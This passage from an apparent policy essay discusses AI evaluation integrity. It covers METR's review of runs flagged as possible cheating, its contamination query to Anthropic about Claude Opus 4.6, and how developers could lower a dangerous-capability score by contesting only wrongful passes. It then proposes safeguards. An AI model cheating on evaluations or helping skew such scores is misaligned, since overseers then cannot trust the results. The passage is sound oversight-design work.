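METR has some of these procedures. Several people check each run that software or staff have flagged as possible cheating before METR changes its score. When Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some of the public tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR kept the tasks. But METR started that exchange, and a rival developer or a member of the public has no right to demand one. Under the EU AI Act, the developer can at least answer the Commission's preliminary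 findings in writing.

Developers will naturally contest only the errors that hurt them. Suppose a model can solve 50 of 100 tasks, but the grader wrongly fails four of those and wrongly passes four others. The errors cancel out, so the score is 50. If the developer gets the four wrongful failures corrected and doesn't mention the wrongful passes, the score rises to 54. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would want a lower score and could contest only the wrongful passes, which would bring it down to 46.

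After a successful challenge, the evaluator should look for errors that raised scores as well as errors that lowered them, and rescore every model that took the same tasks. Critics and rivals should also be able to contest results, through cleared reviewers when the transcripts must stay private. Someone who didn't grade the original test should decide each challenge by a fixed deadline and record the decision and reasons in the log. Until then, the more cautious score should stand, so that a developer can't release a dangerous model just by filing an objection.
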